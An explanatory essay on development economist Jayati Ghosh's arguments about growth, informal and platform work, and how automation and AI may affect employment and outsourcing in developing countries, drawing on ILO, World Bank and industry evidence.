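# Jayati Ghosh on AI, Automation and Jobs in Developing Countries

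## Who is Jayati Ghosh, and how does Ghosh explain the shortage of good jobs in poor countries?

Jayati Ghosh (born 16 September 1955) is an Indian development economist who studies how poorer economies change and why some get stuck. She taught at Jawaharlal Nehru University (JNU) in New Delhi from 1987 to 2020 and has been a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst since January 2021. Much of her research is about employment, particularly women's. She also writes columns for newspapers and for Project Syndicate, which supplies opinion pieces to papers around the world. Her central claim about work is that economic growth does not reliably produce good jobs, and that governments of developing countries are wrong to assume it does. Her writing on automation, and the little she has written about AI, rests on that claim.

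Ghosh took her first degree in sociology, then moved to economics, taking a master's at JNU and finishing a doctorate at Cambridge in 1983. Her CV, published by UMass Amherst, lists consultancies for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, which gave her its Decent Work Research Prize in 2010. It also lists two books on women's work, the subject for which she is best known: *Never Done and Poorly Paid* (2008), on India, and a 2020 edited volume on women in informal jobs across the Global South (the poorer and middle-income countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America).

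In *A Life in Development Economics and Political Economy* (Ghosh and Morgan, 2022), Ghosh describes herself as a "socialist feminist economist" with a broadly Kaleckian approach. Michał Kalecki, a 20th-century Polish economist, thought that unemployment had different causes in rich and poor countries. In a rich country, people are out of work because there is too little spending to keep the existing factories busy. A poor country has too few factories and machines, and necessities such as food are in short supply, so extra government spending may only push up prices. The solution there has to include building new capacity. This partly explains why Ghosh cares so much about what a country produces, as well as how fast its output rises.

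### Informal work, structural change, decent work and care work

Informal work is paid work without a contract, legal protection or social insurance, and in poor countries it includes most self-employment. Street vendors do informal work, as do women who stitch garments at home for a contractor. In *Beyond Trade-offs* (2026), a symposium with the economist Dani Rodrik and colleagues, Ghosh said that 95% of India's workers were informal. Four years earlier, in the interview with Morgan, she had given figures of up to 90% for India and about 70% for the developing world on average. The difference between the two Indian figures probably does not reflect a real change, because both are round numbers given in conversation and estimates depend on how one classifies people who work for registered firms but have no social insurance.

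Informality causes problems beyond low pay. When a rich country goes into recession, unemployment benefits give people who lose their jobs some income, which limits the fall in spending. Ghosh told Morgan that countries with few formal workers mostly lacked this protection when the Covid-19 pandemic struck, so people who stopped working lost their income.

Structural change is the movement of workers from low-productivity farming and petty services into higher-productivity industry and services. Most rich countries became rich this way. In the textbook account, structural change also moves workers from informal to formal jobs, because factories and large offices tend to hire on regular terms.

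The ILO calls the kind of job this process should deliver "decent work". In *Development for Whom?*, a 2017 interview, Ghosh described it as work in conditions of freedom, equality, security and human dignity, supported by such things as fair income, safe conditions and social protection. India fell far short of that standard, and she noted in the same interview that more than 95% of its workers had no pension. Ghosh distinguishes between a job and a decent job throughout her writing on employment. Very few people in a poor country can afford not to work, so a low unemployment rate there is weak evidence of how well they live.

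Care work means looking after children, the old, the sick and households, whether or not anyone pays for it. According to Ghosh in 2017, surveys of how people use their time show that women do about 70% of the world's unpaid work. Official employment statistics leave out nearly all of it, so a woman who spends ten hours a day cooking, fetching water and minding children is counted as not working.

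### Why growth creates too few good jobs

Ghosh gave the simplest version of the argument in the 2017 interview, with India as her main example. When the interviewer pointed out that India had reduced extreme poverty much less than China, she answered that one of the most crucial differences was structural change, because China had moved people into manufacturing on a large scale and India had not. She linked India's failure to move its workforce out of farming to its shortage of formal jobs, and also to persistent hunger, poor health and slow progress in education. Modern services could not supply the missing jobs, since information technology employed less than 1% of the workforce.

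Ghosh traces this to a mistaken goal. Indian policymakers pursued growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces, and assumed jobs would follow. But GDP can rise while employing hardly anyone, or even while making life worse. She has used urban transport as an example. A city congested with private cars generates more GDP than one with cheap, clean buses because people spend more on vehicles, fuel and the resulting medical bills. A government that judges itself by GDP has no particular reason to prefer the buses, or to consider how many people either system employs.

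In Ghosh's explanation, unpaid work subsidizes the paid economy. A worker can live on a low wage and stay fit for work if someone at home cooks, cleans and nurses for free. If the household had to buy those services, the employer would have to pay more or the state would have to provide them. The women who do this unpaid work have less time to earn. Ghosh also argues that because society is used to getting care for free, it undervalues the same work when women do it for a wage, which keeps them concentrated in badly paid occupations. This is a plausible description, but it is hard to say how much of the shortage of good jobs it explains, since women do most of the unpaid work in rich countries too.

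Ghosh has since changed one part of her 2017 diagnosis. At the 2026 symposium she agreed with Rodrik that manufacturing is no longer a source of new employment, though she still thinks countries need it for the knowledge and innovation it brings. Countries that develop later may therefore be unable to follow China in moving workers from farming into manufacturing.

### The "broken links" of 2026

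Jayati Ghosh gave a lecture in London on 12 January 2026 titled "Growth, employment, inequality: Broken links and strategies for the future" (UMass Amherst, *Jayati Ghosh, speech at the Harcourt Memorial Lecture at Goldsmiths*, 2026). Eight days later, she gave the S.D. Punekar Memorial Lecture to the Indian Society of Labour Economics under a very similar title. In that lecture, *The Broken Links between Growth, Employment and Inequality* (Ghosh, 2026), she extended the argument from India to the world.

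In the lecture, Ghosh argues that inequality has mostly not fallen in the way development economists used to expect. They thought growth would first make a country more unequal, because capital earns high returns while labour is plentiful. Then industry would use up the spare labour, workers would gain bargaining power, and inequality would fall. Economists call this rise and fall the Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who found it in data for rich countries in the mid-20th century. But countries with 90% of the world's population now have high income inequality, and the share of world income that goes to labour fell from an average of around 72% in 1980–2000 to just above 65%.

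The higher profits have not paid for much new capacity either. Ghosh reports that American companies took 76.5% of the profits of the world's 4,000 largest non-financial companies in 2015–19, up from 49.5% a decade earlier, yet less profitable firms elsewhere invested more. She attributes this to weak demand. The rich spend a smaller part of their income than other people do, so when income shifts towards them, total spending suffers and firms have less reason to expand. This explanation fits rich countries better than poor ones if Kalecki was right that poor countries lack machines more than they lack customers. But Ghosh argues that demand matters in poor countries too, because a small home market prevents firms from reaching the size at which production becomes cheap.

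The part of the lecture that bears most directly on jobs concerns the employment elasticity of growth, which is the percentage change in employment divided by the percentage change in output. Because output equals the number of workers times output per worker, growth in output is roughly the sum of growth in the two:

output growth ≈ employment growth + growth in output per worker

If an economy grows by 6% and output per worker rises by 5%, employment grows by about 1%, and the employment elasticity is about one sixth. If output per worker does not rise, employment grows by 6% and the elasticity is one. Faster productivity growth, which policymakers usually welcome, therefore means fewer new jobs for the same economic growth.

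Using ILO figures covering about a decade, Ghosh found that elasticities differed widely across regions. In Asia and the Pacific, the elasticity was extremely low, as output and output per worker both grew quickly. In Africa, it was close to one. In the Arab States, it was well above one, so output per worker fell.

A high elasticity is not good in itself. If a second vendor sets up next to the first and they share the same customers, employment doubles but output stays the same. Much of Africa's high figure may reflect work of this sort. Asia's low figure partly reflects the movement of people into more productive work, which Ghosh praised in China. The elasticity shows how many jobs come with growth but not how good they are, and job quality matters more to her argument. In the lecture, she insists that the pattern of growth matters as well as the rate.

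Ghosh also compared yearly growth since 2000 with the share of people aged 15 and over who have work. In high-income countries, the two moved together. In middle-income countries, which grew fastest, the share was mostly flat and fell in many years. In low-income countries, it fell almost continuously until 2022. She concludes that the link between growth and employment has broken completely in many parts of the world.

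That claim goes further than the evidence. If the adult population grows by 2% a year and the share with work stays flat, employment also grows by 2% a year, which is a lot of jobs. The share also falls when teenagers stay at school for longer and when a population ages, and Ghosh does not separate those causes from a lack of work. The data do show that fast economic growth has not been enough to raise the share of people in employment. That is still a serious finding for a country like India, where nearly all existing jobs are informal.

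### Is growth still the surest way out of poverty?

The main objection to this argument is that growth has done more for the poor than anything else. Without growth, governments have little to tax, firms have little reason to hire, and dividing a very small income more fairly still leaves everyone poor. China is the obvious example, and Ghosh herself credits it with most of the slight fall in income inequality among the world's people since 2000. Her comparison of China with India does not show whether the pattern or the speed of growth made the difference, because China also grew faster.

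Ghosh's most recent answer is in *We Economists have done the Maths*, a *Guardian* article of 10 June 2026 that she wrote with Olivier De Schutter, Joseph Stiglitz, Thomas Piketty, Kate Raworth and Jason Hickel. They call growth a "doomed strategy" for ending poverty. They argue that national incomes rose for decades while wages stagnated and work became more precarious, and that endless expansion is impossible on a finite planet. The article introduces a "roadmap" to which more than 400 people contributed over 18 months. The six writers say they do not agree on every detail of policy, so Ghosh may not support each proposal.

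The text is milder than the headline. De Schutter and colleagues accept that many low-income countries still need growth to build roads, hospitals and schools and to create decent jobs. They reject the usual way of getting it, through resource extraction, cheap labour, dependence on exports and rising debt. This concedes a good deal to the objection. The abstract of the January lecture described an economy in which growth, "if it occurs", serves social and ecological ends, but whether growth occurs matters a great deal to a country that cannot yet afford the hospitals it needs. The reply is strong on what governments should aim for. A finance ministry that must show how many decent jobs its plans will create is likely to choose different plans from one that must show only a growth rate.

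### What Ghosh has published on technology and work

Technology has been a recurring interest for Ghosh, but not a constant one, and AI has hardly figured in it. The main items are these:

- 2001: an article with the economist C.P. Chandrasekhar in the *WHO Bulletin*, on information technology and human development.
- 2003: "Exporting jobs or watching them disappear?", a book chapter on trade, technology and employment.
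- 2006: "IT-driven offshoring: The exaggerated development opportunity", again with Chandrasekhar.
- 2016: an essay on technology and employment.
- April 2021: a Project Syndicate column on digital labour platforms, the apps and websites that assign work to people whom their owners usually treat as self-employed.
- November 2025: a column on financial fragility, with a remark about AI shares.
- January 2026: the Punekar lecture, with a few sentences on AI and on technology that displaces labour.

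Ghosh appears not to have written a column on AI and jobs from 2023 to 2026. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Stories by Jayati Ghosh for Project Syndicate* lists 20 columns from February 2021 to December 2025, and the only one on technology and work is the piece on platforms. Macroscan, an Indian economics website, credits Ghosh with 325 articles, and none of the ten it published between October 2024 and February 2026 is about AI or automation. The *Gleaner* prints only a selection of her columns, so there may be one it left out, but AI and employment has not been one of her regular subjects.

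Ghosh's available remarks on AI are mostly about money. Ghosh (2025), in a column that also ran in the Nepali Times as *Can the developing world weather the next financial crisis*, wrote that speculative capital was flooding into AI stocks, driven more by hype than by proven returns. In the Punekar lecture, Ghosh called AI and cryptocurrencies the two policy-generated bubbles behind the recent rise in American investment, and counted AI among the activities that attract investment but create few jobs or even reduce them. Ghosh separately said that technological change now displaces more labour than before, across a wider range of manufacturing and services, but was referring to technology in general, did not name AI and gave no figures.

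Chandrasekhar, her frequent co-author, has said more about AI. *The Mega AI Bubble* (Chandrasekhar, 2026) is about the rush to invest in AI companies, and "The sudden rise of AI Alarmism", published by Macroscan in October 2026, is about the motives behind the industry's own warnings of doom. Chandrasekhar wrote both articles alone, so neither is evidence of what Ghosh thinks.

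## Does Ghosh expect new technology to destroy jobs or to make them worse?

Ghosh expects both, but from different kinds of technology. In *Technology and the Future of Work*, a 2016 essay for the Indian magazine *Frontline*, she separated "productive" from "disruptive" technological change. Productive change, such as automation, raises output per worker. She welcomed it, but thought it would probably cause mass unemployment if governments left it to the market. Disruptive change, such as ride-hailing apps, mainly changes who employs whom and who bears the risk, and she thought it made jobs worse. The essay mentions robots, 3-D printing and machines that can do accountancy, but not AI by name, so applying it to today's AI is an inference.

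### Productive change and the surplus it creates

Ghosh saw little point in resisting automation. She thought resistance would fail, and that machines taking over exhausting or tedious work were something to celebrate. Automation also creates a surplus, because the same output now needs less labour. The effect on employment depends on how that surplus is used. Ghosh wanted it to pay for work that needs many people and improves the quality of life, including care, creative industries, knowledge and entertainment, and some naturally labour-intensive production, such as organic farming and handicrafts.

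Care was the most important item on the list. Ghosh expected the need for it to grow as populations aged and patterns of illness changed. She defined it broadly, to include the work of doctors, nursery teachers and people who do household chores. Paying for the care that women now provide for free would turn existing work into jobs.

Markets do not make this transfer by themselves, because a firm that saves on wages keeps the money. Ghosh wrote that unchecked capitalist markets were more likely to produce "mass unemployment and greater inequality", so she wanted governments to spend more on public services. This spending would create jobs directly, and the people hired would support other jobs by spending their wages.

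An example with invented numbers, not Ghosh's, shows how employment depends on the size of the transfer. A firm pays 100 workers 1 each. It then automates, and 60 workers can make the same output at no other cost. Profit rises by 40, and 40 people lose their jobs. If the government taxes away the whole gain, it can fund 40 care jobs at the old wage. Everyone has work again, and society gets the care on top of what it had before. If the government taxes half the gain, it can fund only 20 care jobs, and 20 people stay out of work.

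Taxing the whole gain would leave the firm with no reason to automate. A government that taxed half could still employ all 40 people by paying them 0.5 each, but this would create the badly paid care work that Ghosh objects to. In her essay, she calls for care workers to have dignity and proper pay, which makes the policy more expensive.

The example also assumes that output stays the same. If automation makes the product cheaper, the firm may sell more and hire again, although output would have to grow by two-thirds before the firm needed 100 workers. New industries may also hire the people who lost their jobs. UNDP's *Lessons from online gig work in India and Indonesia* (2025) notes that new technology has often replaced old types of job with new ones. Ghosh accepts that new jobs can appear, but doubts that markets will create enough of them. Her essay is a short magazine piece with no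 figures or dates for the unemployment she warns about, so it is better read as an argument about what markets fail to do than as a forecast.

### Disruptive change and the return of piece rates

Ghosh thought it odd that people feared automation but celebrated Uber. Companies like Uber use an app to connect customers with people who provide a service. Prices fall at first, which customers like. But the workers are now officially self-employed and are paid for each job.

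Piece rates have long pushed workers to exploit themselves. In Ghosh's account, workers lower their prices to win customers, then work longer hours to make up the difference. They lose income when demand is slack and have to provide for their own safety and social security. She compared this to the "putting-out" system of early capitalism, in which merchants gave families materials to work on at home and paid them by the item. She thought this kind of change was neither inevitable nor especially desirable, and that regulation could control it.

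Ghosh returned to the subject in *Employment in the Platform Age*, her April 2021 column for Project Syndicate. She drew on a report by the ILO, which had surveyed 12,000 platform workers around the world. The ILO estimated that the number of digital labour platforms rose from 142 in 2010 to almost 800 in 2020. Platforms for work in a particular place, such as taxi rides and deliveries, grew almost tenfold, while those for online work, such as translation and coding, tripled. Workers on location-based platforms earned most of their income there. About a third of online workers relied on platform work as their main income, and the share was higher in developing countries.

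The average freelancer in a poorer country made 60% less than one in a rich country, and differences in age, education and type of task did not explain the gap. This is striking because the internet was supposed to make location irrelevant for this kind of work. However, the finding doesn't compare freelancers' pay with pay in other local jobs. An Indian designer could earn far less than a German one and still earn more than a local firm would pay.

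Ghosh concluded that platforms take no responsibility for pay, hours or conditions, and that even highly skilled platform work usually pays piece rates. Workers also pay fees and commissions, often cannot see how the algorithms affect them, and have few ways to complain. But she was less negative than in 2016, writing that where most workers are already informal, platforms "can sometimes be a step to formalization". She did not explain how, but one possible reason is that an app records each job and payment, and a street vendor has no such record.

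The 2021 column also weakens the 2016 essay's claim that disruptive change does not really raise productivity. In the column, Ghosh said that platforms drastically reduce the time and money people spend finding each other. A driver who spends less time looking for passengers can complete more trips, which is a gain in productivity. The better criticism of platforms is about who receives that gain.

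### What platform workers earn now

Recent evidence from India mostly supports Ghosh's worries about location-based work. Janata Weekly's *'Twenty Rupees for Twenty Minutes'*, a first-hand account by a delivery rider, describes a sign-up fee of 400 rupees and a charge of 2,000 rupees for branded clothing and a bag, which the platform deducted from future earnings. At the rate in the title, a rider would need to make 120 deliveries, or work 40 hours, to cover both charges, before buying any fuel. This is one person's experience, but the complaints are common. According to Counterview's *From algorithms to exploitation* (2026), delivery workers across India went on strike on 25 and 31 December 2025 to demand fair wages, social security, an end to ten-minute deliveries and protection from algorithms that lock them out of their accounts.

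AI is the newest problem for online freelancers. *Disruption without Dividend*, a joint ILO–World Bank paper by Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), reports a study by Betai and Chen of one of the largest online labour marketplaces, where most clients are in rich countries and most workers are in developing ones. After the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the number of outsourced service positions fell by an average of 39%, and the total value of outsourcing contracts by 48%. If both figures cover the same contracts, the average contract was worth about 15% less. A relatively small group of freelancers moved to more complex and better-paid tasks.

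This differs somewhat from Ghosh's 2021 warning that workers would feel pressure to accept less because they were competing with unseen people all over the world. These freelancers are also competing with software, which can do some of their tasks for almost nothing. A higher minimum rate per task would ease the pressure from other workers, but could make the competition from software worse.

### Does the argument still work for AI?

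The list of future jobs is now the weakest part of the 2016 essay. Ghosh counted creative and knowledge work among the activities that could employ people displaced by machines, but AI now does much of both. Gmyrek and colleagues cite research showing that demand for freelance writers and translators collapsed after ChatGPT appeared. Another study they cite found that job posts for tasks such as writing and coding fell by 21% relative to posts for manual work, and that image-making tools had a similar effect on image work. Clients can drop a freelancer more easily than a firm can dismiss an employee, so salaried jobs may decline more slowly. Still, it would be strange to rely on these industries to employ people who lose jobs elsewhere.

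The essay's central idea still holds, because it never depended on which labour-intensive activity received the money. If AI produces a surplus, a government can still tax it and hire people to do work that AI does badly. Organic farming and handicrafts are still options, but Ghosh described handicrafts as finding niche markets, which will not employ hundreds of millions of people, so care is the main source of jobs left.

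Care is a reasonable choice because someone has to be present to bathe an elderly patient or stop a toddler from running into the road. Better robots could eventually change this, but wages in poor countries are low enough that a robot would have to be very cheap to replace a carer.

The harder problem is that care cannot easily pay for itself. In *Assumptions, history and rent*, a July 2025 interview with Pérez Caldentey and Torres, Ghosh asked whether it is better for a nurse to look after 100 patients instead of 30. She also repeated the well-known argument that a Beethoven quartet needs as many players today as it did 200 years ago. Ghosh credited this to Kenneth Boulding, though economists usually credit it to William Baumol. Baumol concluded that if wages rise across the economy and a nurse still looks after the same number of patients, nursing becomes increasingly expensive relative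 to manufactured goods.

Removing creative and knowledge industries from the list makes Ghosh's argument depend much more on public money than it did in 2016. Firms in those industries could have sold their products and paid their own staff, but poor families who need care mostly cannot afford to buy it. The argument also depends on retraining, since a redundant bookkeeper would need training to become a nurse, and Ghosh points out that even nursery teaching takes substantial skill and training.

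The same use of AI can also bring about both of her kinds of change. Suppose a company dismisses ten translators, has AI translate everything, and pays freelancers by the page to correct the mistakes. The change is productive because output per worker has gone up, but it is also disruptive because the remaining workers have lost their contracts and moved to piece rates. Nobody knows how common this is. Deshmukh (2026), summarising a white paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, notes that AI has created new roles in India, such as specialists who take over cases that AI cannot handle. Existing surveys do not show whether these are stable jobs or piece-rate work.

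### Patnaik's darker view

Prabhat Patnaik, a Marxist economist who taught Ghosh at JNU, has written about AI much more directly than she has. His *AI and Employment* (2024) argues that AI will cause massive unemployment, and that capitalism is the reason. In his example, a new technology lets 50 workers produce what 100 produced before. A socialist economy could halve everyone's hours at the same pay, or keep the hours and double the output, whereas a capitalist firm dismisses 50 people. They join what Marxists call the reserve army of labour, the unemployed people whose presence makes it harder for those with jobs to ask for higher pay, so wages also stagnate or fall.

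The classic reply comes from David Ricardo, the 19th-century British economist, who argued that machines raise profits, owners invest the profits, and the economy eventually grows fast enough to employ more people than before. Patnaik's first answer is that new machines keep arriving, so job growth may never catch up with job losses. That depends on how quickly jobs are lost and created, which Patnaik does not estimate. The second, stronger answer is that firms invest when they expect to sell more, and people who have lost their wages buy less, so higher profits may not lead to more investment.

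If this is right, Europe's unemployment should have kept rising as it industrialised. Patnaik argues that it did not because Europe had two outlets that no longer exist. About 50 million Europeans emigrated, and European factories sold their goods in colonies such as India, where local craftsmen lost their work instead. These outlets explain less about the decades after 1945, when rich countries automated heavily and still had low unemployment for long periods. One explanation is government spending, which Patnaik thinks no longer works under present-day capitalism.

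Like Patnaik, Ghosh in 2016 expected unemployment if markets were left alone. They disagree mainly about how to prevent it. Ghosh thought more democratic and accountable states could do so by spending the surplus well, while Patnaik puts his hope in workers' struggles. Patnaik's article does not show that public spending has stopped creating jobs, and a government creates a job when it hires a nurse. It is less clear that governments will be willing to raise the money.

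### How many jobs could AI affect?

Neither Ghosh nor Patnaik estimates how many jobs are at risk. Gmyrek and colleagues do, for 135 countries with about two-thirds of the world's employment. They started with an index that scores nearly 30,000 work tasks by how well generative AI could do them, based on a survey of 1,640 workers, expert checks and AI modelling. They treat an occupation as at risk of automation if nearly all its tasks score high, because AI could then replace much of the job. If the scores are mixed, AI is more likely to help the worker, which they call augmentation. They then used employment data to count the people in each occupation.

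About 17% of jobs worldwide fall into the augmentation group and about 8% into the automation group. Total exposure is around 32% of employment in high-income countries and 15% in low-income ones. Less than 3% of workers in low-income countries are in jobs at risk of automation, mainly because few people there work in offices.

The researchers also checked who has internet access. In poor countries, the few people in automatable jobs are mostly online already. Among university graduates in low-income countries, 13.2% are in such jobs, and 72% of those have internet access. Many people whom AI could help are not online. In Guinea-Bissau, only 4.3% of shop assistants have internet access, compared with nearly all in Poland. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that poor countries may get the disruption from AI before the benefits. They also warn of a "white-collar bypass", in which office jobs that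 once gave women and young people a route into good work never appear in large numbers.

This conclusion calls for caution because it is based on what AI could do and who is online, not on observed layoffs in poor countries. An employer may not buy AI even if a clerk has an internet connection, and low wages make replacing the clerk less worthwhile. The index's task list comes from Poland, and the researchers found that people with the same job title in poorer countries do less analytical work, so the index probably overstates exposure there. The connection gap is severe in the poorest countries, but across the countries with internet data, about 85% of the jobs that AI could augment are already connected.

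The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* uses a different method and reaches similar numbers for that region. It classes 22% of jobs as exposed. In 15% of all jobs, AI is likely to complement the worker, while 7% combine high exposure with a greater risk of displacement. The exposed jobs pay better than average and account for 42% of all wage earnings. Advertised demand has already fallen for the most replaceable occupations, including software developers and call-centre agents. Advertisements for teachers followed the same trend as those for less exposed jobs, which mildly supports Ghosh's hopes about care.

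Other World Bank researchers are less worried. The World Bank's *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*, based on 25 countries, predicts that the effects will be slower and weaker where electricity and internet access are unreliable. NDTV's *Why India has less to fear from AI* reports that, according to the Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies, close to the 18.7% in rich ones. These findings can all be true, because most workers in a poor country may notice little at first while a small group with some of the best jobs loses them quickly.

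### Why low exposure does not protect informal wages

AI could reduce the income of street vendors and cleaners, even though their own work has very little exposure to it. This inference combines Ghosh's account of piece-rate work with Patnaik's concept of the reserve army. Ghosh herself has not made this argument about AI.

Few people in poor countries can afford to stay unemployed, as the United Nations Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA, 2025) also notes, so an office clerk who loses a job will soon have to drive a taxi, deliver food, tutor children or open a stall. The people already doing that work then have more competition for the same customers, and no contract or enforced minimum wage stops their prices from falling. If they respond by working longer hours, as Ghosh says piece-rate workers do, the supply of labour grows and prices fall further. When AI destroys an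 office job, it can therefore make many other jobs worse.

The size of this effect depends on how many people move and where they go. Suppose that of 1,000 workers, 900 are informal, in line with Ghosh's lower figure for India, and 70 have formal office jobs at risk, in line with the World Bank's estimate for South Asia. If half of those 70 lose their jobs and turn to informal work, the informal workforce grows by about 4%. If they spread evenly across informal work, wages would probably not fall very much. But former clerks are unlikely to become farm labourers. They will mostly look for work in cities, and those with a phone and a motorbike may crowd into delivery and driving.

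Informal workers would also lose customers. Office workers buy street food, take taxis and pay people to clean their homes, so when they lose their salaries, the vendors, drivers and cleaners lose income. If AI makes the remaining office workers more productive and their employers pay them more, though, they will spend more on these services. The World Bank's estimates suggest that in South Asia about twice as many jobs could gain from AI as are at risk from it, so informal workers might eventually gain more than they lose. But if Gmyrek and colleagues are right that the losses will come first, people without savings cannot wait long for the gains.

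## Can poor countries still grow through exports, and who gains from AI?

Exports can still raise incomes in poor countries, but they will probably create fewer jobs than they used to. For about half a century, the most successful developing countries grew by selling to richer ones, and cheap labour was their main advantage. Automation reduces the labour that goes into each product, so cheap labour is less of an advantage.

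### How cheap labour became an advantage

In export-led industrialisation, a country develops by moving workers into factories that sell to richer countries. The factories can grow despite a small home market, because foreigners can buy far more than local people can. They hire people who earned less in farming or petty trade, and the foreign currency from exports pays for imported machines. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, credit this model with the "East Asian Miracle", the decades of fast growth that made countries such as South Korea rich.

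Outsourcing extended the same idea to office work, such as call centres, coding and bookkeeping done in one country for clients in another. In their January 2006 paper *IT-Driven Offshoring*, Chandrasekhar and Ghosh explained that Indians who wanted to sell a service to Americans once had to move to America. Cheap data links let them do the work from India. They cited wages from the early 2000s, when a telephone operator earned $13 an hour in the United States and less than $2 in India.

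Automation could undo this for factories. Suppose an hour of work costs $20 in a rich country and $2 in a poor one, and shipping a jacket between them costs $3. If a jacket takes an hour to sew, making it in the poor country saves $18 on labour, which more than covers the shipping. If machines cut the work to six minutes, the saving falls to $1.80, which is less than the shipping. It is then cheaper to make the jacket near the customer, provided the machines cost the same in both places.

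Services are different because it costs almost nothing to send a call or a file abroad. Any work that still needs a person can stay in the cheaper country, even if it takes only six minutes. AI is therefore more likely to eliminate call-centre jobs than to bring them back to rich countries.

### Ghosh's doubts about services and foreign markets

Ghosh appears not to have written about AI's effect on outsourcing. Her older doubts about outsourced services concern how few people they employ. In 2017 she put the share of India's workforce in modern services at less than 1%, and it has hardly changed since. According to The Economist's *India's IT sector is surviving artificial intelligence* (2026), about six million Indians work in information technology, around 1% of the workforce.

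Chandrasekhar and Ghosh also doubted in their 2006 paper that the boom could last, and they were too pessimistic. India's software and services industry employed about 650,000 professionals in March 2003 and has since grown roughly ninefold. Yet it still employs only one worker in a hundred, which strengthens the argument that it is too small to move most of the workforce out of farming.

The industry's share of jobs understates both what it contributes to India's economy and how much losing those jobs would hurt. In *AI冲击亚洲外包产业*, a report on Asian outsourcing for the Chinese news site The Paper, Huang (2026) credits the industry with about 7% of India's GDP. That would make output per worker about seven times the national average. The export earnings also help pay for imports, and the employees spend their salaries locally.

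Ghosh also worries about relying on rich countries' markets. In April 2025, US President Donald Trump announced tariffs on imports from most of the world. Democracy Now!'s *Poorest Countries & Global Working Class Face Worst Impacts of Trump’s Tariffs* gave rates of 49% for Cambodia, 48% for Laos and 37% for Bangladesh. Trump soon paused most of the higher rates for 90 days but kept a general tariff of 10%.

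Ghosh argued in her column that month, *The Global South will pay for Trump's trade war* (The Jordan Times, 2025), that the damage had already begun. Buyers were cancelling or delaying orders, which put people out of work. Investors were also selling poor countries' government bonds. In the month to 9 April, the dollar bonds of emerging economies lost 2.9% of their value on average, and those of the Maldives, Sri Lanka, Gabon and Zambia lost more than 10%. Falling bond prices make it more expensive for governments to borrow, so these countries faced higher interest costs just as their exporters were losing orders.

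The column is about tariffs and does not mention AI. It shows that an export strategy can fail for reasons a poor country does not control, but not that a better strategy is available, and Cambodia cannot replace its American customers with domestic ones. Ghosh expected many countries to reconsider their place in the world economy, but admitted that the transition would be dangerous until a credible alternative appeared.

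### Have outsourced jobs started to disappear?

The most detailed evidence on India comes from *AI and Jobs* (Mishra, Kedia and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the Delhi research institute ICRIER, with support from OpenAI. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the researchers questioned 651 people at IT firms in ten cities, 72% of them in person. The firms ranged from startups to companies with more than 10,000 employees. Some large firms supplied more than one respondent, so the survey covered slightly fewer than 651 firms. The researchers mostly asked whether something had risen or fallen, but not by how much.

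Of the respondents, 65% said AI had reduced hiring at their organisation, and 24% said it had increased it. Entry-level jobs fared worst over the previous two years, when 55% of firms reduced their entry-level staff and 35% increased it. Mid-level jobs did better, with 42% of firms reporting an increase and 25% a decrease.

Respondents also named the divisions that AI had affected most, about three per firm and 1,928 in total. In 38% of these, the team had shrunk and output had grown, which is what Ghosh called productive technological change in 2016. Only 11% had a larger team and less output.

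Mishra and colleagues conclude that AI has slowed hiring without reducing total employment. The survey supports the claim about hiring much better than the claim about employment. For total employment, they rely on official figures showing that employment in computer programming and related work rose from 3.8 million in 2021–22 to 5.2 million in 2023–24. Those figures end more than a year before the survey began. More recently, according to Huang, India's top IT companies added a net 17 employees in the first nine months of the 2025–26 financial year, compared with thousands in the same period a year earlier.

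India's annual Economic Survey, a government report, takes a position between these. It found no sudden disappearance of jobs, but extra output was no longer creating as many new ones, according to Storyboard18's *AI infrastructure risks pose threat to India’s IT job engine* (2026). In Ghosh's terms, the employment elasticity of growth has fallen. In April 2026, World Bank researchers similarly found slower hiring at foreign-owned companies and at firms that supply international production chains, according to Policy Circle's *India’s outsourcing industry threatened by AI boom*.

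Call centres show a clearer decline. In October 2026, the workforce data company Revelio Labs published *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, which puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment fell year on year in each of the last eight quarters, but in no earlier quarter since 2009.

The timing alone does not prove that AI is responsible, but Revelio Labs also compared call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. The two grew together until ChatGPT appeared. Since then, call centres have stalled or shrunk while other office jobs have kept growing, which makes a general economic slowdown an unlikely explanation. About half the workers who left went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% moved into the technical and data jobs where median pay was 7% to 13%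 higher.

The Philippines seems to contradict this. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan reports industry figures showing that contact centres and related businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million. Both sets of figures can be right, because the worldwide decline began in rich countries and the Philippines may be getting a larger share of a shrinking total. Its industry also does other work besides answering calls.

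Punongbayan points out that the total cannot show how many people firms would have hired without AI. The industry originally aimed for 2.5 million workers in the wider outsourcing sector by 2028, which required growth of about 9.6% a year. Its new best case is 2.14 million, which requires roughly 4%, close to the recent rate. Punongbayan sees the cut partly as a correction of an unrealistic target. American politicians' proposals to keep call centres in the United States are another threat, because they could lead clients to postpone expansion abroad before any law passes.

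### The industry's reply

Outsourcing companies argue that AI will make their services cheaper, so clients will buy more. Mohit Joshi, who runs the Indian IT company Tech Mahindra, told Fortune (2026) in March that productivity gains would not immediately reduce staff numbers and that demand for human labour would not go away. Mishra and colleagues make a similar argument. They expect firms to cut support staff first, then pass on the savings as lower prices, and eventually hire more people to meet the extra demand.

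Whether this works depends on how much labour AI saves, because employment stays the same only if demand grows as fast as output per worker. Punongbayan cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance helped customer-support workers resolve 15% more problems per hour. To keep employment the same, clients would need to buy 15% more support, which is quite possible. But the chief executive of the Indian staffing firm TeamLease Digital told reporters that two or three people with AI might now do data entry that used to take ten. Demand would then have to rise to between three and five times its old level, and few companies have that much data waiting to be entered.

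The reply is therefore strongest where AI assists a worker and cost has led clients to put off a lot of useful work. Software may fit that description. In the ICRIER survey, demand grew faster for occupations more exposed to AI, including software developers. Mishra and colleagues admit that this may be because firms introduce AI first where demand is already growing.

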